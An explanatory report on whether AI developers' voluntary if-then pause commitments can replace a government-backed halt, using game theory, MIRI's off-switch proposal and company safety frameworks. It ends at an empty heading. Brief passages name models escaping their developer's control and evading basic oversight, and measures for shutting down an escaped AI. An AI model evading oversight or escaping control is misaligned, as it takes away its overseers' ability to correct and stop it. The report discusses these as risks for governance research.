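# AI developers' if-then pause commitments as a substitute for a government-backed stop

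## What a credible stop requires and what an if-then commitment is

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since late 2023, these three and others have published safety frameworks, policies in which each company names the dangerous abilities it is watching for and the safeguards it will have in place if a model acquires them. Some companies go further and promise to pause if a model acquires such an ability before the safeguards are in place. A pause can mean halting the training of new models, their use inside the company or their release to customers.

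The companies made these promises voluntarily, whereas a state can order a halt, send people to check on it and punish whoever breaks it. To substitute for a government-backed stop, the promises would have to produce a credible stop without state monitoring or enforcement. A stop is credible if other developers and governments have good reason to expect that it will happen, cover everyone who matters and last as long as it needs to. Even a company that sincerely intends to keep its promise can fall well short of this standard.

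### Karnofsky's worked example

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and explained it the next year in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, as he defines it, if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to implement them. Most of the primer works through one example.

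The example is a model that could stand in for a human expert on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still have it and would want to use it. If a model coached anyone who asked, people would no longer need the expertise themselves.

Karnofsky's capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is an AI's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He describes this person as having a college education but no deep relevant expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. He suggests that a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent, but he doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

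Nobody can directly test whether a model would enable a novice to build and release a weapon. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to do it, and compare their success with that of a control group. Developers have to use substitutes. They can ask participants to carry out the hardest steps with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. They can have human experts play the part of the AI in a chat channel, then turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. Or they can quiz the model on biology and chemistry, which was the usual method in 2024. Because the quiz is easier than the real task, a model that does badly is probably no substitute for an expert, but one that does well may not be either.

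Even a good test can underestimate or overestimate a model's ability. A model may do better once someone improves the prompts, fine-tunes it or gives it tools, and it may be less able than its score suggests if it has memorised similar problems. Karnofsky proposes guarding against underestimates by having experienced people try hard to draw out the model's best performance, and by leaving a buffer so that the safeguards are required when tests suggest the threshold is near.

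The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the weapons advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model). Both safeguards are needed because anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse. A red team tests the release safeguard by trying to defeat it. To protect the weights, developers have used security guidelines from the research organisation RAND.

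A developer that cannot provide these safeguards should not release the model *or even store it*, and the only sure way to avoid storing a model is not to finish making it. Karnofsky therefore says that the promise probably means pausing further development at the first warning signs. He also allows the company to stop keeping its promise if a developer that has made no such promise is close to building more capable models. Later sections call this exception a competitor clause.

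### The five tasks of a stop

Even if a company makes this promise sincerely, a credible stop still requires five things. Someone must detect that a model has reached the threshold, decide to halt, and carry out the halt. The halt must also cover every developer who could otherwise reach the same capability, and it must last until the safeguards are good enough.

A company can do the detection on its own models, within limits. *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, distinguishes testing whether a model *could* do something dangerous if it tried from testing whether it *would* try. Hubinger thought careful engineering could make the first kind of test reliable, but that nobody yet knew how to do the second. Karnofsky's weapons example needs only the first kind, while a threshold for a model escaping its developer's control would eventually need both.

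A company can also decide to halt, but its motives are a problem as well as its knowledge. It bears the cost of the halt, and it can usually rewrite the policy that calls for one. The evidence will also rarely be clear enough to compel a halt. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low, yet cannot persuade outsiders that it is high. He expected developers to spend a long time in this zone. A promise to halt at a clear threshold gives them little guidance there.

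Of the five tasks, carrying out the halt depends least on outsiders, because a company controls its own computers, staff and customer access. But pausing release can't recover model weights that have already leaked or been made public.

One company's promise does nothing to secure coverage, because coverage depends on what other companies do. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay on AI systems that build their successors, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, that a meaningful slowdown would require participation by multiple well-resourced developers near the frontier, in multiple countries. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and not much else. Participants would also need a way to verify that their rivals had stopped, so that no bad actor could use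 a coordinated slowdown as cover "to jump ahead in secret", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

The number of developers a halt has to cover depends on how far ahead the leader is. A company with a long lead can stop for a while without being overtaken, and Karnofsky thinks it not totally implausible that a few such companies could slow the field somewhat. But pausing uses up that lead. Karnofsky also expects any given capability to get cheaper and easier to produce, which brings in new developers, so a lasting halt has to cover more of them every year. A single company therefore can't keep a halt in place on its own, just as it can't secure coverage on its own.

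The tasks also interact, most awkwardly in the competitor clause. The clause exists to keep a company from standing still while less careful developers carry on, but it also means that a failure to cover other developers can cancel the company's decision to halt. With or without the clause, the commitment doesn't get those developers to stop.

### MIRI's off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, regards human extinction as the likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. In MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) define an off switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure the world would need to halt frontier AI on demand. They distinguish this infrastructure from the halt itself, which would have to be global, cover every dangerous activity (potentially the initial training of a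 model, later training that adds abilities, and deployment) and last for years, perhaps decades. Control of the switch would belong to what they call a legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states.

Building an "off switch" does not commit anyone to using it. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in 2025 that the term means having the capability to impose strenuous restrictions should the political will appear (transcript on openparliament.ca). Barnett and Scher also envision halts of different lengths and scope. They allow that a government might begin with a domestic pause, if its companies had enough of a lead, and use the time to negotiate an international one.

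*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures, in six groups, that would make up the technical part of a stop. Most concern the specialised chips that AI training needs in large numbers. These chips are suitable to control because they can be counted, are hard to hide in bulk, and come from a concentrated supply chain. The paper gives each measure a preliminary grade for technological readiness. "High" means there is no technological hurdle, "medium" means significant effort is needed before real use, and "low" means not even a working prototype exists.

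| Group | Examples | Measures at high / medium / low readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centres | 3 / 1 / 1 |
| Chip manufacturing | Watching for new chip factories; verifiably shutting existing ones | 2 / 2 / 1 |
| Compute monitoring | Limits on computing power for training; usage controls inside the chips | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Other monitoring | Mandatory capability reports; outside evaluations; whistleblower channels | 4 / 2 / 1 |
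| Limiting proliferation | Securing model weights; restricting open release | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Research | Tracking key researchers; banning some work on more efficient algorithms | 2 / 2 / 0 |

None of the plans that Barnett and colleagues compare needs all 35, but all of them need substantial control over chips. They add a separate list for emergencies, such as finding and shutting down the machines running an escaped AI, and concede that this might be impossible once copies had spread to personal computers.

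The grades measure technology, which is often the smaller obstacle. Tracking chip shipments is rated "high", but somebody has to make the manufacturers hand over their records. A developer acting alone can secure its own weights, invite outside evaluators in and decline to publish its models. It can also define capability thresholds, which Barnett and colleagues include among their measures, citing Karnofsky. But it cannot inspect a rival's data centre. The measures divide by who could carry them out, much as the five tasks do.

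The switch would also have drawbacks. The same data centres run harmless and dangerous work, so monitoring would have to be intrusive, and Barnett and Scher acknowledge some risk that a government could abuse the monitoring for authoritarian ends. They think a treaty with the same obligations for all parties would keep that risk relatively low. A long halt would also delay AI's benefits.

### Three views of what a pledge is for

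Hubinger is the most hopeful of the writers here about pledges as a first line of defence. He helped draft Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and argued in 2023 that good policies of this type were a better form of pause. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and that the policy should state that condition. In his scenario, companies first promise to stop scaling up their models at set capability levels. Governments then see the system working and make it compulsory. By the time models might be able to seize control, either researchers can examine a model well enough to show it is safe, or scaling stays blocked until they can. He thought the government step was natural because governments are good at getting the last 20 percent of an industry to comply once 80 percent have accepted a standard.

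In early 2025, a reader commented on *RSPs are pauses done right* that the title claimed too much. The reader thought voluntary policies were unlikely to make companies pause alone until they reached a reasonable level of safety, but that the same policies backed by regulation might be "pauses done right". Hubinger replied that government was already the second step in his plan. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because on his account the voluntary commitment has to hold only until regulation is in place. The longer that takes, the more the plan relies on the commitment.

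Karnofsky sees the pledge as a trial run for regulation. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he warned that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low. He proposed that companies spend a year or two publishing and testing their commitments, followed by formal standards and outside audits, and then regulation based on what had proved practical. He also thought conditional commitments would be easier to agree on than an immediate pause. By 2026 he was working at Anthropic and had led the revision of its policy, which now presents many of the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that the goals were to push companies to build safeguards sooner, give lawmakers tested material, and spread a shared understanding of the risks, and that a substantial voluntary pause had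 never been a core goal. He did not believe that such a policy would lead any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly by itself.

On this view, a pledge can succeed even if it never leads to a halt. This makes the view a coherent defence of pledges, but it gives little reason to treat them as a substitute for state power.

MIRI's researchers hold that only a state-backed system can deliver the stop. Barnett and Scher reach this view by considering a scenario they call Light-Touch, in which governments leave most decisions to the companies. They judge it extremely unsafe because companies race one another, foreign states steal the models, and nobody can hold everyone back. MIRI's *Summary* of April 2026 described the situation at that time as Light-Touch and repeated that a stable moratorium must be lasting, global and enforceable. A company's promise about its own conduct cannot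 meet any of these conditions for the industry as a whole.

Critics in the comment thread under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* make the further charge most directly, that pledges may delay a real stop. One recalled that around 2023, people worried about AI had to either ask governments to limit training directly or develop tests and conditional promises, and guessed that about 60 percent of the field's talent and money had moved to the second plan. Another commenter thought the general claim overstated. Barnett and colleagues give a more concrete reason to worry about lost time, warning in their technical work that international tracking of AI chips will get harder the later it starts. If pledges persuaded governments to wait, they would have made that tracking harder.

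It is harder to say whether they persuaded anyone. A defender of the policies replied in the same thread that there had been almost no political support for regulation meant to slow AI down immediately, and more for rules about testing and safeguards. If that is right, the work on pledges did not displace a stop that was otherwise achievable. The critics answer that political support is partly something people create, and that frontier developers could have spent those years telling the public a pause was possible and desirable.

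## Theory: when rivals keep a promise to pause

Suppose developers A and B have each promised to pause training at the same capability threshold, and both have now reached it. No government is checking on them. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If both continue, each gets 1, because neither gains a lead and both run the risks of a race. If one continues alone, it gets 4 for taking the lead, and the other gets 0.

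A does better by continuing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. B faces the same payoffs, so both continue and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to pause doesn't help, because it changes none of the four payoffs.

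Now lower the payoff for continuing alone from 4 to 2. Perhaps customers would shun a company that broke its word, or perhaps its managers fear what they would build. These are A's payoffs in the two games:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 | 0 |
| A continues, prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| A continues, trust game | 2 | 1 |

In the trust game, A does best by doing whatever B does. If *p* is the chance that B pauses, A can expect 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from continuing. Pausing is at least as good when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 1/2. A promise from B could therefore change A's choice, for example by raising A's estimate of *p* from 0.4 to 0.6. But if each expects the other to continue, both will continue, and neither could have done better by pausing alone.

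### More rivals, and a penalty

Suppose there are many developers, and any one of them can spoil the stop by continuing. A company that pauses then gets 3 only if every rival pauses, and *p* becomes the chance that all of them do. If each rival pauses with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a company with five rivals can expect all of them to pause with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. That is above 1/2, so the company should pause. With seven or more rivals the probability is below 1/2, and the company should continue. With eleven it is only 0.31. For a pause among twelve companies to hold, each company would have to believe that each of the others will pause with a probability of at least about 0.94. A pause can therefore fail because new companies have entered, even if no company has become less trustworthy.

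The prisoner's dilemma changes if a developer that continues incurs a penalty *F* with probability *d*. Continuing then yields 4 − *dF* if the rival pauses and 1 − *dF* if it doesn't. Once *dF* exceeds 1, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors would catch only one breach in four, the penalty has to be larger than 4, the full payoff from continuing alone. If they would catch nine in ten, a penalty of 1.2 is enough. A state can raise *d* by sending inspectors and *F* by imposing fines or closing data centres, even for companies that never promised to pause.

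These payoffs are invented. In the prisoner's dilemma only their order matters, but the thresholds of 1/2 and 1 depend on the exact numbers. The games also assume that all companies have the same payoffs, decide once, can't see each other's choices and must either pause completely or not at all. The most doubtful assumption is that rivals decide independently. A frightening incident might make all eleven rivals pause together, so that all of them pausing would be about as likely as one pausing. Or one known defection could trigger the competitor clauses in the other companies' policies.

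### The racing model

Real companies can also cut back on safety without breaking any promise outright. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

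In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). So if the number of teams doubles, each team halves its safety level (unless safety was already at its maximum).

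Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting some values into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
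| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.25 | 75% | 89% | 83% |

Knowing more about rivals usually increases the danger. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so the leader takes larger risks when its rival is closer. The exception, shown in the bottom row, is when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. Full information is then safer than private information, though total ignorance is safer still.

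Pause agreements need openness about whether rivals have stopped, whereas the teams in this model learn how capable their rivals are. But an inspector who can confirm that a rival has stopped will probably also find out how far it had got, so the result still looks like bad news for pause agreements. The model also assumes that the race ends at a finishing line. If AI companies are instead in an endless contest to stay ahead, each win brings a smaller prize, which reduces the temptation.

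### Conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, identified five conditions that would make companies more willing to cooperate on safety. Each corresponds to a number in the games above. High trust means a higher *p*. Shared upside raises the 3 that both companies get from a joint pause, and shared downside lowers the 1 that both get from a race. Low exposure raises the 0 that a company gets if it pauses alone. Low advantage lowers the 4 that a company gets if it continues alone, which is the change that turned the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game.

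A competitor clause lets a company resume as soon as it sees a rival continuing, so the company loses only the time it takes to find out. This makes a pause safer to promise, which is presumably part of the clause's appeal to a company such as Anthropic, whose promises have come to depend on what competitors do. Game theorists have studied such conditional promises, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes the main difficulty. The parties have to reveal their commitment strategies to each other, or even their models' source code, which may be impractical. A simpler problem is that no company will pause first if each is waiting for the others.

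Askell and colleagues thought that one-off games make cooperation look harder than it is, because real companies meet again and can retaliate. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with probability *δ* of another round after each one. Each pauses until it discovers that the other has continued, then continues for good. A gets 3 a round if it keeps its promise. If it breaks the promise, it gets 4 a round until B finds out and 1 a round afterwards. If B needs *k* rounds to find out, A does at least as well by keeping the promise when *δᵏ* is at least 1/3. With *δ* = 0.8, the pause holds only if B would find out within four rounds.

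Repeated interaction helps companies keep a promise to pause only if they detect breaches quickly and expect many more rounds. Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-off game. Recursive self-improvement is the obvious example, because a company that expected the next round of research to decide the competition would have little reason to fear retaliation.

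### Reputation, recruitment and fear of disaster

People who think pledges can work will object that AI companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because their leaders say they want a pause. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Amodei's preference fits both games, since even in a prisoner's dilemma everyone prefers a joint pause to a joint race. Hassabis's answer, taken literally, fits only the trust game, but he lost nothing by giving it.

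A damaged reputation is a penalty *F*, which deters a breach only if *dF* exceeds the gain from continuing. Askell and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that the market would punish carelessness enough. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex AI system is, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. Their argument was about unsafe products, but it applies more strongly to a secret training run, which customers can't see at all, and to a breach that the company can describe as a reasonable reading of its own policy.

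Competition for staff can both encourage and discourage a pause. Many employees care about what they are building. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on slowing development, which Fudenberg and Koh describe in a later paper as urging the US government to support an international effort to build the necessary tools. A reckless company could lose such employees, though it is telling that they asked for a government's help. But Askell and colleagues count scarce research talent among what the leading company can capture. A company that paused alone might please its cautious staff and still lose researchers who want to work on the newest models.

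Fear of disaster is the strongest of the three. In the prisoner's dilemma, let *D* be each company's expected loss from a disaster that may happen if anyone continues. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 − *D* by continuing, so A pauses if *D* is above 1. But if B continues, A gets −*D* by pausing and 1 − *D* by continuing, so A continues however large *D* is, because a disaster, unlike a penalty, also hurts a company that paused. Shared fear therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, in which A pauses if the chance that all its rivals pause is above 1/*D*. With *D* = 2 that chance has to be above 1/2, and with *D* = 10 above 1/10.

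So enough fear can make up for weak trust, but every company has to share it. A company that puts *D* below 1 will continue whatever the others do, and one such company is enough to prevent a full stop. The calculation also assumes that one company continuing is as dangerous as several. If A could noticeably lower the risk by stopping alone, it might do so without waiting for the others.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government. Two firms each choose how fast to advance their capability, from zero to one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between those limits. Once the leader is ahead of safety, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. "Pacing" means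 advancing no faster than safety does, so it is more a slowdown than a halt.

The outcome depends on how the effective rate of disaster from racing compares with two amounts of lost profit growth. If both firms pace, each gives up (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If one firm paces alone, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, which is more. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the losses are 0.5 and 1. If the rate of disaster is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above 1, a race in which both always go at full speed is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't. In between, both pacing and racing are stable, and the firms need to trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a rate of 0.9, in which a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced, a small loss but enough to stop a firm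 that cares only about profit from slowing down.

Others have reached similar results for countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that states are in a prisoner's dilemma, arguing in part that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues find that two self-interested states will both pause if they think losing control of a superintelligent AI would be bad enough. But they also find a case in which the leader is frightened enough to pause and the laggard uses the opportunity to race.

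*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed rather than safety. Past a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little experimental evidence to the theory. It paired up participants, who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money immediately, but added to a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The paper concluded that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind could all produce unsafe choices, and that attitudes to risk alone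 didn't explain them. This suggests that people weigh their fear of disaster against their fear of losing, though the participants were in a very different position from a company's board, and the risk fell only on the person who took it.

### Hidden progress and the passage of time

The results so far assume that firms can see each other's newest models. When Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its newest model until release, pacing became harder to sustain in the middle range of risk, where trust matters. A firm can speed up in secret, and by the time its rival notices, the lead is too large to close. In that range, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor with ongoing access to a developer's systems and staff, could shorten that delay.

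Faster detection does not always help, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. The firms can stop together on a set date, or one can stop first and count on the other to follow. Quick detection helps the firm that stops first, but it also makes it less risky to ignore the set date, keep going and see whether the rival stops. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all, and disaster is likely enough that even this chance can be enough for them to stop together. If news of a stop takes on average more than about 2.3 units of the model's time to arrive, the firms can stop together. If it takes less than about 0.56, one can stop first. Between those values neither approach works, and the firms race until disaster.

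*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreement between two countries that monitor each other, and finds that it gets harder to sustain over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster and its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause, but fewer than six after two years. The agreement holds for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

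The figures come from an invented scenario, but the mechanism would also apply to companies, probably more harshly. Gan finds that a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and the leading companies are closer to equal in computing power than most pairs of countries are. Companies would also have to pay for the monitoring themselves.

### Coordinated pausing

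In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, turned the idea of a joint pause into a procedure for companies. It has five steps:

1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already released, and publishes no related research.
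3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they have met a set safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett left the hardest definitions open, including which results count as failing and which models count as similar. They also described four ways to run the scheme, which differ mainly in who would catch a company that carried on and what it would cost that company:

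| Version | Who would notice a breach (*d*) | What a breach would cost (*F*) |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Whistleblowers, the public | Bad publicity |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Contractual penalties |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor with access to everyone's models | Damages for breach of contract |
| Required pausing | A regulator with powers to investigate | Fines |

Alaga and Schuett liked voluntary pausing least. They expected public pressure to fade if pauses were rare, and thought the money to be made from a very profitable model might outweigh it anyway. A contract is stronger, but courts in many countries can't easily force a company to keep its agreement, so a developer could pay the penalty and keep training. To prevent that, the parties would have to set the penalty, *F* in the game, above the value of the lead. Alaga and Schuett also doubted that developers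 would sign a binding pause agreement.

They thought the mutual auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable. An auditor would apply the same tests to everyone and could pass on a warning without the companies having to talk to each other. It would raise *d* but have little effect on *F*. The nuclear industry's experience suggests this limitation matters. Askell and colleagues compare its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with the chemical industry's less successful Responsible Care programme. They suggest the nuclear body may have done better because a government regulator could monitor it and impose real sanctions.

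Alaga and Schuett wanted the law to require pausing eventually, and companies might even welcome that. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it. It proves that a legal minimum for safety can make the product safer and leave both companies better off, because it commits each of them to something that neither would do alone. But a minimum set too low can lead the first company to cut its own spending on safety, making the product less safe than it would be with no rule.

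The versions that rely on companies alone also have a legal problem. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a joint promise not to release a product closely resembles such an agreement. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, pointed to Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits and voids agreements that restrict competition, and to Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, which forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. They warned that American courts might not accept public benefit as a defence.

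Alaga and Schuett suggested several ways to lower the legal risk. Companies could make their promises separately, without discussing them. They could announce a dangerous discovery without mentioning any plan to pause, or let an auditor spread the news. They should also avoid sharing commercially sensitive information or retaliating against developers that stay out. Most of these precautions weaken the pause. Companies have less reason to trust each other if they can't discuss their plans, which lowers *p*, and ruling out retaliation removes one source of *F*. Using an auditor is the main exception, since the auditor can pass on information that the companies can't safely exchange themselves. Alaga and Schuett also noted that other industries have received antitrust exemptions on matters of public importance, but AI companies would need a government to grant them one.

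## Policy texts: what companies have promised

A promise to pause can influence rivals only if they know what the company has promised. They can learn from its safety framework which capability triggers the promise, whether the company will then stop training or only withhold the model from customers, who decides, and how easily the company could rewrite the rule. They can sometimes also see that the company has promised very little, but they can't learn from the framework whether it will keep its word.

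### The Seoul commitments

The promise with the most signatories is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI developers. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it would keep the risks below them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep the risks below those thresholds.

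As written, this covers training as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards, and the commitments include no inspector or penalty. In terms of the games above, any *F* comes only from a company's reputation. Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it remained committed to fulfilling what it had agreed to in Seoul.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares companies' published frameworks. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore published no framework that METR counted, a year and a half after the summit.

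The number of published frameworks has since become a less reliable guide to how many companies have made voluntary promises. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, so a new one may only reflect the law. A company can also have more than one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a second document explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

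METR also found that eight of the twelve policies had conditions for halting development and nine had conditions for halting deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither. Naver, Amazon, xAI and Cohere had all signed a promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't contain, but they left it out of their own policies.

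### Stopping training or withholding release

A policy can count towards METR's tally and still commit the company to very little, so the wording matters.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains one of the plainest promises to halt training. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI may keep training such a model under tight security, but may not release it until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

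A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by making a dangerous biological agent from start to finish without human help. OpenAI promises that it will then "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has worked out what the safeguards should be. But OpenAI also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while it develops a Critical model, so working them out isn't enough to continue. The framework's example safeguards are for the High level, and OpenAI published no Critical standard alongside them, so a rival reading the framework couldn't tell how long a Critical halt would last.

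The Critical threshold for self-improvement may also come late. A model can reach it either by being a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months", which is the lagging indicator. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example. If OpenAI relied on the lagging indicator, it could build about three new generations in three months before it had to halt.

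Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no comparable instruction to halt. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. It distinguishes security measures, which protect a model's weights, from deployment measures, such as refusal training and monitoring. When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind requires adequate deployment measures "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". When a model reaches a critical level for AI research, Google DeepMind also requires deployment measures for high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating that research, but not for further development.

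That leaves security as the only condition on further training. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security on a RAND scale for each capability, but it can continue training below that level if it judges its security adequate on other grounds. METR listed Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development, based on the previous version of the framework. The current version implies at most a halt that lasts until Google DeepMind has improved its security or decided that it is good enough.

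Google DeepMind also has a lower threshold for models that might resist human control. A model reaches it if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. The company promises to assess the risk from such models periodically and add safeguards to their internal use if necessary.

METR quotes the policies of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI as they stood in December 2025. Meta makes the clearest promise of the four, saying it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and it can't mitigate the risk. But Meta's policy covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so a model that automated AI research would not trigger the promise.

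Microsoft also covers AI research, as part of what it calls advanced autonomy, and rates each capability as low, medium, high or critical. It prefers qualitative thresholds because they give it flexibility, but they also make it harder for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed one. xAI relies much more on numerical benchmarks, which would be easier to check, but it describes them only as thresholds it "may utilize". Amazon promises that when a model crosses a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards", which does not commit it to stop training.

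| Company | Capabilities covered | Conditions for withholding release | Conditions for halting training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Yes, from the High threshold | Yes, at Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Yes, until it judges the remaining risk acceptable | Only if it judges security inadequate |
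| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, at its critical threshold, if it can't mitigate the risk |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Yes | None |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Yes | None |

### When a halt would start

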